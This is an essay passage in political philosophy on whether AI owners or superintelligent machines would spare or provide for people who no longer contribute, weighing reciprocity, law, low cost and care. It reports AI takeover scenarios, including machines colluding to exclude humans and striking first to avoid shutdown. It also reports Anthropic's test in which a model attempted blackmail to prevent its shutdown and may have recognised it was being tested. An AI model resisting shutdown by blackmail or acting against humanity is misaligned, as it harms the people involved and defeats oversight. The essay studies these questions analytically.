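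### What people are owed when they have nothing to offer

Allen Buchanan rejected this kind of theory in 1990, arguing that basic rights depend on a person's own needs and capacities, regardless of whether the person can help or harm others. He has also pointed out that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others organise the work. For example, someone who can't read might manage well in a farming village but be unemployable in an office. If the owners of AI build an economy that has no place for most people, that exclusion hardly proves that the owners owe those people nothing.

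Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, distinguishes a bargain for mutual advantage from rules that could survive impartial appraisal. John Rawls had proposed finding impartial rules by imagining people choosing them without knowing which person they would turn out to be. Barry sees no reason in principle to include only humans. The negotiators could meet aboard Noah's Ark without knowing their own species. But he doubts the exercise achieves much, because once we concede that bears suffer when people set dogs on them, we already have a reason to stop, and asking what we would want if we were bears only adds puzzles.

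Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories confuse two questions, who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. A parliament, for example, can pass laws to protect babies, who have no part in making them. She thinks justice requires that everyone have certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live a life of normal length, in good health and safe from violence. She bases this requirement on people's dignity, which, unlike Kant, she does not think depends on rationality alone.

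This is a much more believable account of what people owe one another than Gauthier's. His theory would leave an orphan with poor prospects unprotected unless somebody powerful happened to be fond of her. But his critics have to explain how much people are owed, which Gauthier at least tries to calculate.

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, defends a position between the two. He thinks some duties, such as not torturing people and saving someone from drowning when doing so takes little effort or risk, hold however the other person behaves. The duty to share wealth fairly is different because its point is to create a relationship of mutual respect, which one side can't do alone. But he distinguishes people unwilling to contribute from those unable to. A severely disabled person who produces very little shows no disrespect. By the same reasoning, workers who lost their jobs to machines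 would keep their claim to a fair share, as long as they were willing to contribute if they could.

The powerful may ignore such a duty, however sound it is. Barry rejects mutual advantage as a theory of justice, but thinks Hume's conditions have "impressive explanatory power" as a theory of when moral constraints actually work. They account for victorious armies that enslaved the people they defeated, and for the way humans treat other animals. Zagorac also cites Barry's remark that humans could be in the position of the weak creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology. Something other than the duty would then have to restrain the stronger party.

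### Law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the law could restrain a party that no longer needs others. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she needs the locals to respect her savings, even if they don't share her values. Hanson suggests that humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves.

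Suppose people and a thousand different AI systems all own shares in the same companies. If most of the systems voted to cancel the human shares, the rest would have to wonder whose shares would be next. Older systems would have particular reason to worry, since newer ones would soon surpass them too. Taking people's property might also damage institutions the systems relied on, much as a default on the samurai's bonds would have hurt Japan's banks.

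This protection is weaker if the strong can rob one group without threatening anyone else. Under English common law, a married woman's wages and movable goods generally belonged to her husband, until Parliament changed this in stages from 1870. For centuries, men lent to, traded with and sued one another under the same legal system, and few seem to have thought their own property was in danger. Settlers likewise respected one another's title to land they had taken from native people. Machines could easily distinguish humans from themselves, so they might be just as confident that a rule denying humans property would never apply to them.

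In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of superintelligence, expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They might be able to check that a promise was sincere by inspecting one another's code, but people couldn't do this reliably and so couldn't take part in the agreement.

Hanson's case is stronger if machines gradually join existing human institutions. Contracts, pensions and company registers would then mix human and machine property, and separating them could be expensive. His case would be much weaker if machines set up their own institutions.

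Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights so that humans and AI systems can trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) begins with a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with ours. People would want to switch it off or change its goals, and it would have an incentive to stop them. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, even if both would be better off at peace.

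To see how trade could help, suppose each side scores 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the victim scores 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and score 1.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who wronged them. If these rights allowed trade that raised each side's payoff from peace by 2 points, to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because a surprise attack would still score only 4. Each side would still need some trust in the other, because staying peaceful scores 0 if the other side attacks.

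But people would have to supply something worth 2 to the machine. If they could offer only 0.5, peace would be worth 3.5 to the machine, and it would do better to attack. Comparative advantage usually leaves some gain from trade, but that gain may be smaller than the value of the other side's land. The proposal is therefore most promising while machines still need people. It could also shorten that period, because machines that own property could buy what they need to become independent. That is a reason to consider the limits on AI ownership that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

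Law can restrain human owners too, because they need it to protect them from one another. A man owns a data centre only as long as courts, police and rival owners accept his claim to it. If he had enough obedient machines to defend it by force, he would no longer need their acceptance.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors suggest designing AI systems that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. A robot guard designed this way would not evict a tenant with a valid lease. Such systems would replace some of the protection that people lose when rulers no longer rely on soldiers who can disobey, but they would not stop an owner who could get the law changed.

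Law restrains machines only if there are several of them and none can safely defy the rest. Hume also imagined beings that could each survive and reproduce alone, and he thought they would be incapable of justice because they had no use for it. A single machine that could repair and copy itself, with no rival strong enough to threaten it, would be in much the same position.

### Low cost

A party with enough resources might spare people because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of what it has. For example, nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so a machine that could collect the rest might leave us our share. Yudkowsky rejects this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

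The Earth's share follows from its radius, 6,371 km, and its distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million km. The Earth blocks light like a flat disc, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives

πr² / 4πd² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would not miss $77, but you can't get it from him by pointing this out. In the same way, a machine that wanted as much energy as possible would have a use for the last two-billionth.

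Sparing the Earth would also take some effort. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and keep the collectors' waste heat from overheating the planet.

The comparison shows that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous, but it is less useful for predicting what a wealthy party will do. Arnault has to turn down most requests because so many people would like $77, whereas there is only one Earth. He also evidently gives away large sums when he cares about the result. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million, nearly three million times $77, to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral.

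Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, had already made this kind of reply in online discussions in 2023. People care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thought AI systems might too. If sparing humanity took less than a billionth of a machine's resources, even slight concern could be enough. That April he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent, so he thought there was about an even chance that most humans would survive a takeover. These are one informed person's guesses, but they show how much can depend on whether a machine cares slightly or not at all.

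A machine that cared only slightly about humans might not save very many of them. It could be satisfied with a few thousand in a reserve, or with detailed records of their brains. Sparing people would also be a bigger sacrifice before the machine expanded into space, when the Earth would be all it had and people would be using much of what it wanted. They might also build a rival. The machine could therefore decide to get rid of people early on, even if it would have spared them later.

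For human owners, the relevant cost is supporting everyone else. Giving 8.2 billion people $1,000 a year each would cost $8.2 trillion, or roughly 7 per cent of the world's current output. If AI made the world economy 100 times as large and prices stayed the same, this would fall to about 0.07 per cent. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. If owners gave the same share of their income, they could keep everyone from starving.

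Land and energy would probably become more expensive, since the owners would want both for their machines. Even if supporting people stayed cheap, that alone wouldn't restrain the powerful, whether human or machine. They would still need some care for those people, or fear of them, to pay at all. The German asylum patients cost the state very little, but the men who planned their deaths didn't care enough about them to pay even that.

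### Care

Hume relied on compassion to protect the weak creatures he imagined, but Zagorac finds that compassion, as he describes it, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can pity anyone, but they mostly help their family and friends. Hume admired those who were generous to strangers, but seldom thought generosity was required. Compassion also leaves the strong to decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac retells the philosopher Michael Ridge's example of a spaceship crew who find people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The people understand the danger but refuse to leave, so the crew, convinced that they are doing good, move them to another planet by force.

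Human sympathy for animals has similar limits. Barry observes that people feel it mainly for pets and animals like them, and that most animal suffering is a by-product of pursuing "profit or publication" rather than the result of sadism. The owner of many machines might treat his gardener kindly and never think about a town whose water his data centres had used up.

Yet powerful countries have sometimes made large sacrifices for people who were of no use to them. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for about 60 years. That is several times the share that rich countries now spend on foreign aid. The campaign also damaged the sugar industry in Britain's own colonies.

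Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's campaign against the slave trade largely to religious reformers, whose votes mattered because the main parties were closely matched. The reformers' sympathy for enslaved Africans was effective partly because British governments needed their support. Someone who didn't need anyone's support would be restrained only by his own conscience or that of his friends.

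Developers can try to build care into machines. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought trying to keep AI systems submissive would fail, because they would be much smarter than us and find ways around the controls. But he admitted he didn't know how to create these instincts. Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that she wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and agency.

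Hinton is right that a mother's care doesn't depend on her baby being useful. But that care evolved because babies carry their mothers' genes, and it is usually strongest towards a mother's own children. A machine has no such connection to people, so its designers would have to make it care about all of them. They would also have to decide how far it should respect people's choices. A good mother stops a toddler from running into the road, but adults would not want a machine to treat them like toddlers for life. A machine that cared deeply about people but thought it knew best could behave like Ridge's crew.

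Developers also cannot easily check whether they have succeeded. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs of one version of the test. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But Anthropic had trained that model to be helpful and harmless, and it still attempted blackmail. A later model that passed the same test might care more about people, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

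In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people should approach AI systems with gentleness and curiosity, partly because the systems may turn out to have moral worth. But he also wants people to remember that the systems may not be gentle in return. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard.

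In another essay of the same year, *An even deeper atheism*, he asks why anyone who distrusts machines with unlimited power should trust humans with it. Russell's worry about incomplete objectives also applies to people, since one person's values may leave out what others care about, and nobody has seen how a person would behave with that much power. An owner who was kind to his neighbours while he needed their goodwill might change once he no longer needed it. His kindness would be safer to rely on if other people could still stop him, and the same is true of a machine taught to care.
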